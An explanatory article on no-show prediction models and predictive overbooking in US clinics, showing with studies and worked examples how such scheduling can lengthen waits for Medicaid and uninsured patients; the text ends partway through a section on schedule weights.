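# No-show prediction, overbooking and longer waits by insurance status

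## Missed appointments, double-booking and insurance status

Overbooking a medical appointment means giving one slot to more patients than the clinician can see in it, expecting that some will not come. Clinics in the United States do this because patients miss many of their visits, and some clinics now use software to estimate which patients will be absent. If two patients share a 9:30 slot and the software gives each a 40% chance of missing the visit, there is a 64% chance that at most one will come. If both come, the clinician sees one at 9:30, the other waits until about 9:50, and the next appointment probably starts late too. If the patients who share slots are more often uninsured or on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, then uninsured and Medicaid patients will wait longer on average, even if the clinic does not use insurance status to schedule them.

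### How often patients miss appointments

A no-show is a booked appointment that the patient neither attends nor cancels in time for the clinic to refill the slot. In *Prevalence, predictors and economic consequences of no-shows*, Kheirkhah, Feng and colleagues (2016) studied the Veterans Affairs (VA) medical center in Houston and counted a cancellation as a no-show if it came too late, usually on the day itself, for anyone else to take the place. In *No-Show Rates in a Cardiology Clinic During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Sawalha, Fancher and colleagues (2025) counted patients as no-shows if they had not checked in by 15 minutes after the scheduled time, and excluded cancellations from the data. Published rates may therefore differ partly because studies define no-shows differently.

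Even so, definitions alone can't explain such a wide spread. Ordinary medical practices are at the low end. *No-show fees in medical practices on the rise* (2025), from MGMA, the trade association for medical group managers, puts the rate at 7% in 2019, about 5% in the pandemic years and 6.81% in 2023. *Patient Portal Use Associated with 21 Million Fewer Visit No-Shows in 2024* (Bartelt, Sandberg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 1.6 billion outpatient visits in Epic's medical records system. Patients with an online account missed 6.2% of visits, and patients without one missed 7.9%. *No-Show Rates in an Academic Otolaryngology Practice* (Yuhan, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) reports a much higher rate of 18.3% at an academic ear, nose and throat practice from 2019 to 2021.

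The highest recent figures come from safety-net providers, the hospitals and clinics that treat people whether or not they can pay. Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, found a no-show rate of 23.0% in primary care at a safety-net system in Fort Worth. Sawalha and colleagues found that cardiology clinics in Kansas City lost 28.4% of 45,817 visits to no-shows between 2019 and 2022. Blalock, Corona and colleagues (2026), in *Estimated no-show rate from the electronic record strongly correlates with endoscopy no-show*, report that patients at another safety-net hospital missed 32.1% of their first scheduled endoscopies. Higher figures call for some caution. Fox, in *This FQHC slashed its patient no-show rate with AI in 3 months*, gives 336,600 no-shows for 2022 at a New York group of federally qualified health centers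 (FQHCs, community clinics with federal funding), but that is almost every visit the group scheduled and did not complete, so the count probably includes cancellations.

No-show rates also vary by specialty. At a single Houston hospital, average rates from 1997 to 2008 ranged from 12.6% in audiology to 25.7% in gastroenterology. *To charge or not to charge* summarizes a systematic review of 105 papers from around the world, which found an average of 23% overall and a median of 57.3% for psychiatric care.

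No-show rates also differ by insurance within a single clinic. In Kansas City in 2019, Sawalha and colleagues found that patients on Medicaid missed 32.4% of their cardiology visits and uninsured patients on the hospital's discount plan missed 34.0%. Patients on Medicare, the federal program that mainly covers people over 65, missed 24.5%, and those with Blue Cross, a private insurer, missed 17.5%. Two other private insurers had no-show rates near 25%, but on only 270 visits combined. The statistical association between insurance and attendance was weak, so insurance is a poor predictor of whether any one patient will attend. Medicaid patients kept two thirds of their visits, and double-booking those slots could have made them wait.

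### What a missed visit costs

Kheirkhah and colleagues reasoned that an empty slot loses close to the full average cost of a visit, because the staff are there whether or not the patient comes. They estimated the loss at $196 per no-show in 2008, or $14.58 million that year across ten clinics of the Houston hospital. The figure is old, and it is probably too high because the researchers had no data on walk-in patients who filled some of the gaps.

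Peng (2023), in *Predicting Patient No-Shows in Community Health Clinics*, notes that no-shows harm patients as well as the clinic. The patient who misses the appointment goes without care, and another who needed care that day may have been told the schedule was full. At the St. Thomas Community Health Center in New Orleans, Peng's case study, patients missed about a quarter of appointments, so the clinic in effect ran at 75% of its capacity while people were asking for visits.

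Clinics first try to prevent missed appointments with reminders and fees. Reminders help a little. At the Houston hospital, reminder letters and later a central telephone line each coincided with a fall in no-shows of roughly one percentage point. Fees are common, charged by 42% of the practices that MGMA polled in January 2025, but they are hardest on the patients with the least money. Neither measure does much for a patient whose shift changed or whose bus did not come. *About 1 in 3 medical groups see higher no-shows in 2026* (Harrop, 2026) cites a survey in which 81% of providers named forgetting as the leading cause, while patients more often named work conflicts, weather and emergencies. In Harrop's own poll of 190 medical groups that August, 32% reported more no-shows than in 2025 and 10% reported fewer. Some of the groups with rising rates said they were double-booking to make up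 for missed appointments.

### Blanket and predictive overbooking

The older method of overbooking treats all patients alike. A clinic adds a fixed number or percentage of extra patients every day, based on past absences, much as airlines and hotels sell more places than they have. But absences vary from day to day, so the waiting room fills up when more patients attend than expected. The clinic cannot then turn away a patient who has fasted for a procedure the way an airline rebooks a passenger.

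*Preventing Patient Absenteeism* (Reid, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) compared blanket overbooking with predictive overbooking at a VA endoscopy clinic in Los Angeles. The researchers built a statistical model that gave each patient a no-show score, the estimated probability of missing a given appointment, and followed 1,426 real appointments over four months of 2013. With one patient per slot, about 6 of the 16 places available on an average day went unused. Filling the openings the model predicted would have cut that to about half a place. Overbooking at a blanket rate of 34% would have done nearly as well on average, but with more days far over or far under capacity. The clinic could also have found the right rate only in hindsight, because its quarterly no-show rate varied between 19% and 38%. At a blanket rate of 38%, more than one day in ten would have run at least four patients over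 capacity.

These are projections, because the clinic booked no extra patients during the study. In the same data, the model flagged 494 appointments as likely no-shows, but the patients came to 177 of them.

One way a clinic can use such scores is to add them up to decide how many extra patients to book and when. Peng describes a display of this kind at St. Thomas: if an hour holds four 15-minute appointments, each with a 25% chance of a no-show, the expected number of misses is one, and the clinician may add a fifth patient. (If the fifth patient is as likely to miss as the others, all five will still come about 24% of the time.) The Los Angeles model did much the same for each day. This method doesn't require the patients who share a slot to be those with high scores.

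Predictive overbooking matters for unequal waits when individual no-show scores decide which patients share a slot. Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, describe systems that find the patients with the greatest no-show risk and schedule them into overbooked slots or right after them. Two patients who share a slot will both come 81% of the time if each has a 10% chance of missing the appointment, but only 36% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Pairing the patients most likely to miss therefore produces the fewest collisions, in which both patients come. When a collision does happen, it involves patients with high scores who came anyway.

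It is hard to say how many clinics double-book patients based on a no-show score. Agovi and colleagues report that more than 142 health care organizations use Epic's no-show model. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, a federal report on survey data from the American Hospital Association, found that 71% of US hospitals had some predictive AI in their records system in 2024. Use for scheduling rose by 16 percentage points in a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* None of these figures separates clinics that double-book based on a score from clinics that only use it to choose whom to call. The New York centers in Fox's article used their software to choose whom to call, and their clinicians' schedules were typically overbooked before it was introduced. But a clinic could easily move from one use to the other.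 Blalock and colleagues suggest using the Epic score, which has insurance type among its inputs, for both outreach and predictive overbooking.

### Payers and the two kinds of wait

The payer is whoever pays for the visit. Hospitals often record the payer category as "financial class". Most working-age Americans have private insurance, usually through an employer, though some buy it themselves on the Affordable Care Act Marketplaces. Medicare covers people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. The states and the federal government jointly fund Medicaid. Self-pay patients have no insurance and pay the bill themselves, often at a discount. People move between these groups. Harrop notes that the number of people with active Marketplace coverage fell from 22.1 million in 2025 to 19.2 million in February 2026, after enhanced federal subsidies ended.

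Medicaid usually pays clinicians less than Medicare or private insurers do because each state sets its own Medicaid fees under pressure from its budget, whereas Medicare uses a national formula and private insurers negotiate. The *Medicaid-to-Medicare Fee Index* from KFF, a health policy research organization, puts Medicaid fees in 2024 at 75% of Medicare's for the same services, and at 66% in primary care. State figures range from 52% in Rhode Island to 132% in Montana, and the index excludes the managed-care plans that now cover most people on Medicaid. Low fees give clinics a reason to deliberately favor privately insured patients. Predictive overbooking can lengthen Medicaid patients' waits even when a clinic has no such intent, so anyone who finds longer waits among these patients will have to distinguish between the two explanations.

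Anyone comparing waits by insurance status will also have to specify which wait they mean. Days to appointment is the time between a patient's request and the date of the visit. The in-clinic wait is the time from the scheduled start, or from arrival if the patient comes later, until the clinician is ready. Low fees plausibly increase days to appointment for Medicaid patients when a practice takes few new ones and the rest must look elsewhere. Overbooking tends to reduce days to appointment, because every extra patient the clinic sees today leaves the queue, but it lengthens the in-clinic wait on days when attendance is good. Everyone who requests an appointment benefits from the earlier dates, while the longer in-clinic waits affect patients in and just after the double-booked slots.

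A scheduling system that never ranks patients by payer may still make the patients of one payer wait longer. A patient could not tell this from a single late start, and a clinic that tracks only its average wait would not see it either. The strongest evidence concerns race and comes mainly from simulated schedules, in which Samorani and colleagues found that Black patients of one large specialty clinic would wait about 30% longer than its other patients. Extending that result to insurance status requires arguing that no-show scores would place patients of one payer in different slots, and that those slots would lead to longer waits.

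## How a no-show model comes to track insurance

A no-show model is a formula that developers fit to a clinic's past appointments and then use to estimate how likely patients are to miss future ones. If patients with one type of insurance missed visits more often in the past, the formula will usually give them higher risk scores on average, whether or not it includes insurance as an input.

### From past appointments to a score

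Developers start from a table with one row for each past appointment. The Marshfield Clinic, a mostly rural health system in Wisconsin, built the model it uses for overbooking from 1,260,083 appointments in 2021. Shour, Jones and colleagues (2023) report in *Development of an evidence-based model for predicting patient, provider, and appointment factors* that each row held the patient's age, sex, ethnicity, language and zip code, insurance codes from the past year, and the number of visits kept and missed in that year. Each row also held the hour, weekday, length and department of the visit, the days to appointment, and whether the patient had confirmed.

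Each row also needs a label that records whether the patient came, which requires deciding how to label cancellations. Abou al ardat, Tuan and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Likelihood of Missed Appointments in Primary Care*, studied about 1.1 million appointments at family medicine clinics in Pennsylvania. No-shows made up 6.9% and same-day cancellations another 6.8%, so counting both as missed would roughly double the rate. Harris (2016), in *Essays in Appointment Management*, a dissertation prompted by scheduling at VA clinics, concluded that no-shows and cancellations are different behaviors and that schedulers should treat them separately. The choice can also affect which patients look unreliable, because someone who can phone from a desk the day before is recorded as canceling, while someone whose shift changes an hour before the visit may be recorded as a no-show.

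The simplest common model is logistic regression. It multiplies each input x by a weight b, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability p that the patient will miss the visit:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a no-show. Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Developers represent categories such as payer with columns of ones and zeros, so a Medicaid column contains 1 for Medicaid patients and 0 for everyone else.

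In the Kansas City cardiology figures, the no-show rate was 17.5% for Blue Cross patients and 32.4% for Medicaid patients. A model of these two groups with a Medicaid column as its only input would have b₀ = −1.55 and b₁ = 0.82, and it would give each patient their group's no-show rate as a score. The odds of a no-show are about 2.3 times as high for Medicaid patients.

If developers add past no-shows and days to appointment to this model, the weight on Medicaid will probably shrink, because the new inputs account for part of the same difference. The gap in average scores will not shrink, because a standard logistic regression with a Medicaid column gives each group an average score equal to its actual no-show rate in the training data. A small weight on insurance therefore doesn't show that scores are similar across payers.

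More flexible models can combine inputs in ways that developers did not specify. Marshfield uses boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Such a model can learn that a distant appointment date matters more for patients who have missed visits before. A neural network can learn similar combinations by passing the inputs through several layers of weighted sums. The gain over a simpler model can be small. Liu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning approaches to predicting no-shows in pediatric medical appointment*, compared a neural network with logistic regression at a primary care clinic of Boston Children's Hospital. The network identified 83.0% of no-shows and logistic regression identified 80.2%, and they thought the difference might not justify the extra computing. But flexible models are also better at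 reconstructing a missing input, such as insurance, from the others, since a patient over 65, for example, nearly always has Medicare.

Every weekday, Marshfield's software uses the finished model to give each outpatient appointment in the next two weeks a no-show score, and flags those scoring 0.4 or above. It then recommends one extra booking for every six flagged appointments, with at most two extra bookings per provider per day.

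### Who misses appointments, and why

Few studies report no-show rates by payer, and the Kansas City figures are among the clearest. Other large data sets mostly show differences in the same direction. In the Pennsylvania study of 109,328 patients, Abou al ardat and colleagues found higher rates of missed appointments, including same-day cancellations, among people with little or no insurance, people who did not speak English, and ethnic minorities.

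One study from West Virginia is weak evidence on insurance in either direction. In *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care*, Hathaway, Yanamala and colleagues (2025) rank Medicaid third among the inputs to their model and state that Medicaid patients have higher no-show rates. But in their counts for about 209,000 visits, Medicaid patients failed to complete about 41% of their visits and other patients about 47%. Uncompleted visits made up 44% of the total, so they almost certainly include cancellations, and families without Medicaid may have canceled more. The paper also gives, at one point, exactly the same numbers of appointments and patients as the Boston study.

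Gaps by race and income also appear where insurance plays little part. In *Enhancing Health Equity by Predicting Missed Appointments in Health Care*, Yang, Madanian and Parry (2024) analyzed 1,080,566 outpatient visits at a public hospital in New Zealand, where taxes pay for hospital care. Māori and Pacific patients had the highest no-show rates and more often lived in deprived areas, while European patients had the lowest rates. Low income and the difficulties that come with it can apparently produce such gaps even when patients have the same payer.

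The reasons patients miss visits fit this explanation. Hathaway and colleagues list forgetting, work conflicts, and trouble finding childcare, arranging transport and paying. In New Zealand, no-show rates were high among people in their twenties and for appointments on working days, which Yang and colleagues attribute to work. Medicaid patients have low incomes and are more likely to have unpredictable shifts or no car. Insurance is therefore a marker for these problems, but a rough one, because many Medicaid patients have a car and regular hours.

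### How payer enters the score

Insurance affects a score most directly when it is an input to the model. Marshfield's model uses insurance codes, and its second most important input, after past no-shows, was membership in a Medicare plan from the health system's own insurer. Membership probably lowers the score, because most members are over 65. Patients over 60 missed 2.9% of their visits, compared with 11.8% for patients aged 21 to 30. The Pennsylvania model and Epic's model also use insurance. In Boston, Liu and colleagues kept insurance but removed race, ethnicity, language and the need for an interpreter because they feared that overbooking would give vulnerable patients worse slots.

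A model that leaves out insurance can still track it through proxies, which are inputs that vary with payer closely enough to carry some of the same information. The top input in West Virginia was employment status. Since private insurance usually comes with a job, a column for full-time employment partly duplicates a column for private insurance. Location can also be a proxy. The Pennsylvania researchers linked patient records to local socioeconomic data, according to HealthDay's *Model Developed for Predicting Missed Appointments in Primary Care* (2025), and their inputs included an index of neighborhood deprivation. *Predicting pediatric diagnostic imaging patient no-show and extended wait-times* identifies household income, single caregivers and English proficiency as significant indicators of no-shows, and all three plausibly differ between patients with Medicaid and those with private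 insurance.

Location can be closely related to group membership. In the New Zealand data, Māori made up 7% of the people counted in the least deprived areas and 35% in the most deprived areas. A model that used only the deprivation index would still tend to give Māori patients higher no-show scores.

In Boston, removing the inputs related to race caused no significant loss of accuracy. Race may have added nothing to the prediction of attendance, or the remaining inputs, including insurance, may have carried the same information. The accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations.

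Past no-shows are usually the strongest predictor. They ranked first at Marshfield, in Boston and in New Zealand, and Harris found that even a few recent appointments can indicate whether a patient will show up. In the New Zealand data, the chi-square statistic, which measures how strongly each trait is associated with missing an appointment, was 118,461 for past no-shows, 17,098 for ethnicity and 2,655 for neighborhood deprivation.

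A patient's record of missed visits differs by payer if attendance does, even though it seems fairer than a zip code because it concerns the patient's own conduct. If every Medicaid and Blue Cross patient missed visits at the Kansas City rate for their payer, 79% of the Medicaid patients and 54% of the Blue Cross patients would have at least one no-show on record after four appointments. The actual shares would be lower because misses are concentrated in fewer people. The record also doesn't show whether a patient forgot the visit or missed it because the bus broke down. Someone who missed two visits in the spring because they had no car may keep a high score after buying one. If long waits discourage patients from returning, overbooking itself could add no-shows to their records.

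Azara Healthcare, a software vendor, describes a no-show prediction tool that omits race, ethnicity and zip code but uses no-show history, days to appointment, and recorded problems with transport and childcare. The transport and childcare records would help a clinic decide whom to offer a ride. In an overbooking system, they would raise the no-show scores of patients who already have the most trouble getting to the clinic.

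New patients have no attendance history at the clinic to offset their group's average, so their scores depend more on the other inputs. Marshfield's model scores them from administrative and basic demographic data. Insurance and its proxies probably matter most for these patients.

Booking further ahead can also raise a patient's no-show score. At Marshfield, patients missed 4.3% of visits booked up to 15 days ahead, 6.1% at 16 to 30 days, 7.4% at 31 to 60 days and 7.7% beyond that. In West Virginia, completed visits were booked an average of 48 days ahead, and uncompleted visits 82 days ahead. According to Medical Economics' *Can AI predict no-shows before they happen?* (2025), days to appointment was the most influential input in the final Pennsylvania model.

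This raises Medicaid patients' scores only if clinics book them further ahead than other patients. None of these studies reports days to appointment by payer, so this is plausible but unmeasured. If a clinic does book Medicaid patients further ahead, its own practice would make them look less reliable. A Marshfield patient whose visit moved from next week to next month would go from a group with a 4.3% no-show rate to one with a 7.4% rate. Some of that difference comes from urgency rather than delay, because patients with urgent problems tend to get early dates and have more reason to come.

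### How accurate the scores are

Researchers usually report a model's accuracy as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen missed appointment has a higher score than a randomly chosen attended one. A model that scores appointments at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

The most informative test of a widely used model comes from Fort Worth, where Agovi and colleagues compared scores from the first version of Epic's no-show model with actual attendance at 12 community clinics between May 2022 and April 2023. They used one appointment for each of 92,457 adults, of whom 42.9% paid for their own care or relied on a charity care program. The AUC was 0.58, which means the model ranked a missed appointment above an attended one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

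AUC measures only ranking. An overbooking system also needs calibration: of the patients with a score of 30%, about 30% should miss the visit. In Fort Worth, the average was almost exactly right, as the predicted number of no-shows was 99% of the actual number. The individual scores were much less reliable. To check them, researchers fit a line between predicted and actual log odds:

ln(actual odds) = a + b × ln(predicted odds)

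Here b is the calibration slope, which is 1 when the actual risks are spread out as widely as the scores. Agovi and colleagues found a slope of 0.41, so the actual differences between patients, in log odds, were less than half as large as predicted. The model overestimated risk for patients with high scores and underestimated it for those with low scores.

If the scores were right for patients at the clinics' average no-show rate of 23%, a slope of 0.41 would mean that patients with a score of 50% miss only about 33% of their visits, and patients with a score of 10% miss about 17%. A clinic that double-books two patients with scores of 50% expects both to come 25% of the time, but both would come about 45% of the time, so the error affects the high-scoring patients who share slots.

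Other studies report much higher AUCs.

| Study | Setting | Appointments | No-show rate | AUC | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agovi and colleagues | Safety-net primary care, Fort Worth | 92,457 | 23.0% | 0.58 | Outside users |
| Shour and colleagues | Rural health system, Wisconsin | 1,260,083 | 6.0% | 0.83 | Developers |
| Abou al ardat and colleagues | Family medicine, Pennsylvania | 1,118,236 | 6.9% | 0.85 | Developers |
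| Yang and colleagues | Hospital clinics, New Zealand | 649,758 | About 5% before exclusions | 0.92 | Developers |
| Liu and colleagues | Pediatric primary care, Boston | 161,822 | 20.3% | 0.97 | Developers |

Part of the difference probably comes from who did the testing. The four higher figures come from developers who built and tested each model on data from the same health system. The Fort Worth researchers tested a commercial product as it ran in their clinics. *From prediction to practice*, a study of missed MRI scans, notes that researchers have paid more attention to developing no-show models than to using them in clinics.

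Liu and colleagues randomly assigned the appointments in the Boston data to training and test sets. The data contained about eight appointments per patient, so most patients in the test set would have had other visits in the training set, which makes the test easier than predicting for new patients. Even a crude rule that each visit would turn out like the patient's previous one caught 77.2% of no-shows. This surprisingly high figure suggests either that these families were unusually consistent or that the inputs included some information about the outcome.

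Some appointments are also easier to predict than others. Nearly half of Marshfield's visits were by patients over 60, who rarely miss, so age alone separates many attended visits from missed ones. Same-day appointments are also easy to predict. In West Virginia, they made up 8.5% of completed visits but only 0.9% of uncompleted ones. Agovi and colleagues excluded same-day appointments, as Epic recommends. Marshfield's model could also use a patient's confirmation, while the Fort Worth scores were calculated three to seven days before the visit.

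A model can have a high AUC even when most of the patients it flags show up. In Marshfield's test data, the model flagged 60,844 appointments, and patients missed only 17.5% of them. All had scores of at least 0.4, so if the scores had been calibrated probabilities, patients would have missed at least 40%. Marshfield avoids the worst of this problem because its rule of one extra booking per six flagged appointments follows the actual no-show rate. A system that treated the scores as probabilities would calculate at most a 36% chance that two flagged patients would both come, when the true figure would be about 68%.

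A common way of handling rare events can inflate a model's scores. When few patients miss visits, developers often discard many of the attended ones to balance the training data. In their best model, Yang and colleagues kept two attended visits for each missed one. In a clinic with an 8% no-show rate, that step multiplies the predicted odds of a no-show by nearly six, so a patient with a true risk of 10% would get a score near 40% unless someone corrected it afterward.

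A score can have low accuracy and still sort patients by payer. If a clinic had equal numbers of Medicaid and Blue Cross patients who missed visits at the Kansas City rates, a model that used only their insurance would have an AUC of 0.60, slightly higher than that of Epic's model in Fort Worth. It would also rank every Medicaid patient as more likely to miss a visit than every Blue Cross patient.

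### Equal accuracy and unequal slots

Developers who check a no-show model for fairness usually ask whether it is equally accurate for different groups. Wen-Jan Tuan of Penn State and colleagues published the final version of the Pennsylvania model in *Annals of Family Medicine* in 2025. Medical Economics reports that they found no significant performance bias by sex, race or ethnicity, and calls this a sign of the tool's potential for equitable use. The article also states that the model identified no-shows with 85.2% accuracy, but that figure is almost certainly an AUC, since it matches the AUC of 0.85 in the team's earlier abstract. In Boston, the AUC differed by less than one percentage point between racial groups, and Liu and colleagues decided they needed no further fairness methods.

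These tests are useful because a model that worked well for white patients and badly for Black patients would misdirect reminders and extra bookings. But an AUC calculated separately for Medicaid or privately insured patients only compares patients within that group. It doesn't measure how high one group's scores are relative to the other's, which determines who ends up in a double-booked slot.

A made-up clinic has 1,000 Medicaid patients and 1,000 privately insured patients. Its model scores each patient's no-show risk as either 40% or 10%, and the scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups. The clinic double-books everyone with a score of 40%.

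| | Medicaid | Private insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a score of 40% | 600 | 200 |
| Patients with a score of 10% | 400 | 800 |
| No-show rate | 28% | 16% |
| AUC within the group | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Patients who attend | 720 | 840 |
| Attending patients who were double-booked | 360 (50%) | 120 (14%) |

Half of the Medicaid patients who kept their appointments were in double-booked slots, compared with one in seven of the privately insured. A fairness test based on AUC or calibration would detect no problem, because the model is equally accurate for both groups. The gap comes from the difference in no-show rates, which a calibrated model has to reproduce. Calibration ensures that Medicaid and privately insured patients with the same score carry the same risk, which is a real argument for the model, but it does little to help the 360 people who were double-booked and came anyway.

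A clinic would have to compare average scores by payer, or the share of each payer's patients above the cutoff, to find such a gap. The tests in Boston and Pennsylvania measured accuracy by race or sex. Agovi and colleagues also broke their results down by race and ethnicity, not by payer.

Their figures show that making a model more accurate can make treatment less equal. The AUC was 0.58 for both Black and Hispanic patients and 0.60 for white patients, so the model ranked patients about equally well in each group. But the number of no-shows it predicted was only 86% of the actual number for Black patients, compared with 105% for white patients. If the clinics had used these scores for double-booking, this error would have kept some Black patients out of shared slots. Correcting it would raise Black patients' scores relative to white patients' and put more Black patients in those slots.

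## How the optimizer chooses whom to double-book

In predictive overbooking, one program predicts no-shows and a second, the optimizer, assigns patients to slots. The optimizer uses each patient's show probability (one minus the no-show probability) to search for the lowest-cost schedule. Its cost formula doesn't include insurance status and can weight all patients' waiting time equally. Even so, the lowest-cost schedules tend to put patients with low show probabilities in double-booked slots or the slots right after them.

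### The schedule cost

The usual objective is to minimize the expected value of a weighted sum:

schedule cost = (w₁ × waiting) + (w₂ × idle time) + (w₃ × overtime)

Waiting is the total minutes all patients wait. Idle time is the minutes during the session when the clinician has no patient to see, and overtime is the minutes the clinician works after the session's scheduled end. The expected value is the average over every combination of patients who might come, weighted by how likely each combination is. Zacharias and Pinedo (2014) minimize this sum in *Appointment Scheduling with No-Shows and Overbooking*, and Samorani and colleagues measure a clinic's performance with the same three quantities.

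The weights express how many minutes of waiting the clinic would accept to avoid a minute of idle time or overtime. The clinic sets them or accepts the ones its software vendor chose. A high weight on waiting favors patients, because it leads to schedules with fewer people in the waiting room and more gaps for the clinician. A high weight on idle time favors keeping the clinician busy, so it helps to have an extra patient waiting. A high weight on overtime favors staff who want to go home on time and managers who would have to pay them to stay, and it moves crowding earlier in the session.

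Researchers usually give the clinician's time at least as much weight as the patient's. Khalilpourazari and Hashemi Doulabi (2026), in *Stochastic Appointment Scheduling with Patient-and-Time-Dependent Probability Distributions*, test weights on clinician idle time of 1, 5 and 10 times the weight on patient waiting, and weight overtime at 1.5 times idle time. At the highest setting, six idle minutes for the clinician count as much as an hour's wait for a patient. These ratios are conventions taken from earlier scheduling studies and may not match what any clinic wants, but favoring the clinician is realistic. Keşrit, Sriskandarajah and Stauffer (2025), in *Block Scheduling in Two-stage Outpatient Clinics*, note that many clinics put their clinicians' efficiency first. Their own scheduling method does the same, and can make each patient wait up to 16 minutes longer.

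Zacharias and Pinedo also allow each patient's waiting time to be weighted differently. A clinic could deliberately favor privately insured patients by giving their waiting time more weight. In the example below, waits are unequal even though every patient's waiting time has the same weight.

### Five patients in four slots

In *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022) credit Zacharias and Pinedo with showing that schedule cost is lowest when the patients with the lowest show probabilities fill the overbooked slot or the slot right after it. Shanklin and colleagues call these slots undesirable because patients in them wait longer. They illustrate the result with five patients, labeled by race, and four 30-minute slots between 9:00 and 11:00.

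The same schedule layout can illustrate differences by insurance status. In this made-up example, patients a and b have private insurance and a show probability of 0.9. Patients c, d and e are on Medicaid and have a show probability of 0.7. Every visit takes exactly 30 minutes, and everyone who comes is on time. The clinic books a at 9:00, d and e together at 9:30, c at 10:00 and b at 10:30.

The expected waits follow from the chance that each delay happens:

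- Patient a never waits, because nobody comes before them.
- Patients d and e both come with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. One of them then waits 30 minutes, which adds 14.7 minutes to the expected total.
- Patient c waits 30 minutes if d, e and c all come. The probability is 0.49 × 0.7 = 0.343, which adds 10.3 minutes.
- Patient b waits 30 minutes if d, e, c and b all come. The probability is 0.343 × 0.9 = 0.309, which adds 9.3 minutes.

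The expected total wait is 34.3 minutes. When b has to wait, the session also ends 30 minutes late, so the expected overtime is 9.3 minutes.

Dividing each group's total expected wait by its expected attendances gives the average wait per patient who attends. The three Medicaid patients have a total expected wait of 25.0 minutes and 2.1 expected attendances, or 11.9 minutes each. The two privately insured patients have 9.3 minutes and 1.8 attendances, or 5.1 minutes each. The average Medicaid patient who keeps the appointment therefore waits more than twice as long as the average privately insured patient who does.

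If the clinic instead puts the two privately insured patients in the shared slot, the gap nearly disappears:

| Schedule (9:00; 9:30; 10:00; 10:30) | Total wait | Overtime | Wait per attending Medicaid patient | Wait per attending privately insured patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a; d and e; c; b | 34.3 min | 9.3 min | 11.9 min | 5.1 min |
| c; a and b; d; e | 53.2 min | 11.9 min | 13.8 min | 13.5 min |

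But the more equal schedule is worse on every quantity in the cost formula. Patients a and b would both come 81% of the time, and when they did, d and e would also be delayed. Total waiting rises by 19 minutes and overtime by nearly three. Idle time rises by the same amount as overtime, because the five patients bring an expected 117 minutes of work to the 120-minute session in either schedule. The more equal schedule therefore has a higher total cost under any positive weights, and an optimizer that compared the two would pick the unequal one without any information about insurance.

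The equal schedule doesn't help the Medicaid patients in this example either. Their average wait rises from 11.9 to 13.8 minutes, and the gap closes mainly because the privately insured patients wait much longer. Samorani and colleagues change the optimizer's objective to address the separate question of whether a clinic can shorten the worst-off patients' waits with little loss of efficiency.

### Why low show probabilities go together

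The example follows a general pattern, which is easy to prove for a session with one extra patient and one double-booked slot. Let p and q be the show probabilities of the two patients who share the slot, and let r₁, r₂ and so on be those of the patients in the slots after it. With 30-minute visits:

expected total wait = 30 × pq × (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + …)

expected overtime = 30 × pq × r₁ × r₂ × … , up to the last patient

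Both totals start with pq, the chance of a collision, so the two patients least likely to come should share the slot. The next factor, r₁, is the chance that the patient right after them comes. If that patient stays away, the clinician uses the free half hour to catch up and nobody later in the day is affected, so the third least reliable patient should go there. In the five-patient example, swapping b and c, so that the reliable patient is scheduled right after the shared slot, would leave overtime unchanged but raise total waiting from 34.3 to 37.2 minutes.

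Neither formula includes patients with appointments before the shared slot. These patients never wait, and their absence can't shorten a delay that starts later, when both patients arrive for the shared slot. The clinic gains most by giving the earlier slots to the patients most likely to show up.

Real sessions are harder to optimize because a clinic may add several patients, visits vary in length, and one patient's waiting may count more than another's. Zacharias and Pinedo say they only partially characterize the best schedule. They offer a rule that orders patients by a single index number calculated from each patient's characteristics. Armony, Atar and Honnappa (2018) report in *Asymptotically optimal appointment schedules with customer no-shows* that Zacharias and Pinedo found explicit solutions for some special cases and relied on numerical experiments for the rest. Faridimehr, Venkatachalam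 and Chinnam (2019) report in *Managing access to primary care clinics using robust scheduling templates* that LaGanga and her coauthor concluded that nobody could draw general conclusions about how to construct an overbooked schedule.

The pattern can fail, as an example in *Clinic scheduling models with overbooking for patients with heterogeneous no-show probabilities* (Zeng, Turkcan and colleagues, 2009) shows. The clinic in the example maximizes profit, defined as revenue from the patients who come minus penalties for patients left over at the end of each slot, and visit lengths are random. It has two slots and can book up to two reliable patients and one patient who is half as likely to come. Of the 18 possible schedules, the most profitable puts the two reliable patients together in the first slot and the unreliable one alone in the second, for a profit of 10.66. Pairing the unreliable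 patient with a reliable one in the first slot, and booking the other reliable patient second, earns 10.59. Random visit lengths probably explain the reversal, because two short visits can fit in one slot, which reduces the harm when both patients come. The difference in profit is under 1%, but a clinic's own software could still produce a different pattern from the five-patient example.

Zeng and colleagues also prove a result that helps to explain when low-scoring and high-scoring patients are worth adding. If a clinic adds one patient to a given slot in an existing schedule, the change in profit is

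show probability × (revenue per visit − expected penalties if the patient comes)

The part in parentheses depends on the slot and on who already has an appointment, but not on the new patient's reliability. If it is positive, a reliable patient adds more profit than an unreliable one. If it is negative, because the slot is so crowded that one more arrival would cost more than it earns, the patient least likely to come reduces profit the least. A clinic that has to fit everyone in will therefore tend to put unreliable patients in the crowded slots, while a clinic that can turn people away has a reason to refuse unreliable patients.

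The formula could also account for payer explicitly, through revenue. Zeng and colleagues assume every visit earns the same amount. If a clinic entered what each insurer pays, Medicaid patients would usually bring in less per visit, and the optimizer would rank patients partly by payer. The standard schedule cost has no revenue term, so revenue differences can't explain the unequal waits in the five-patient example.

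### How the weights decide which slot to double

So far, the clinic has double-booked the 9:30 slot. It could pick any of the four, and the formulas give the best arrangement for each:

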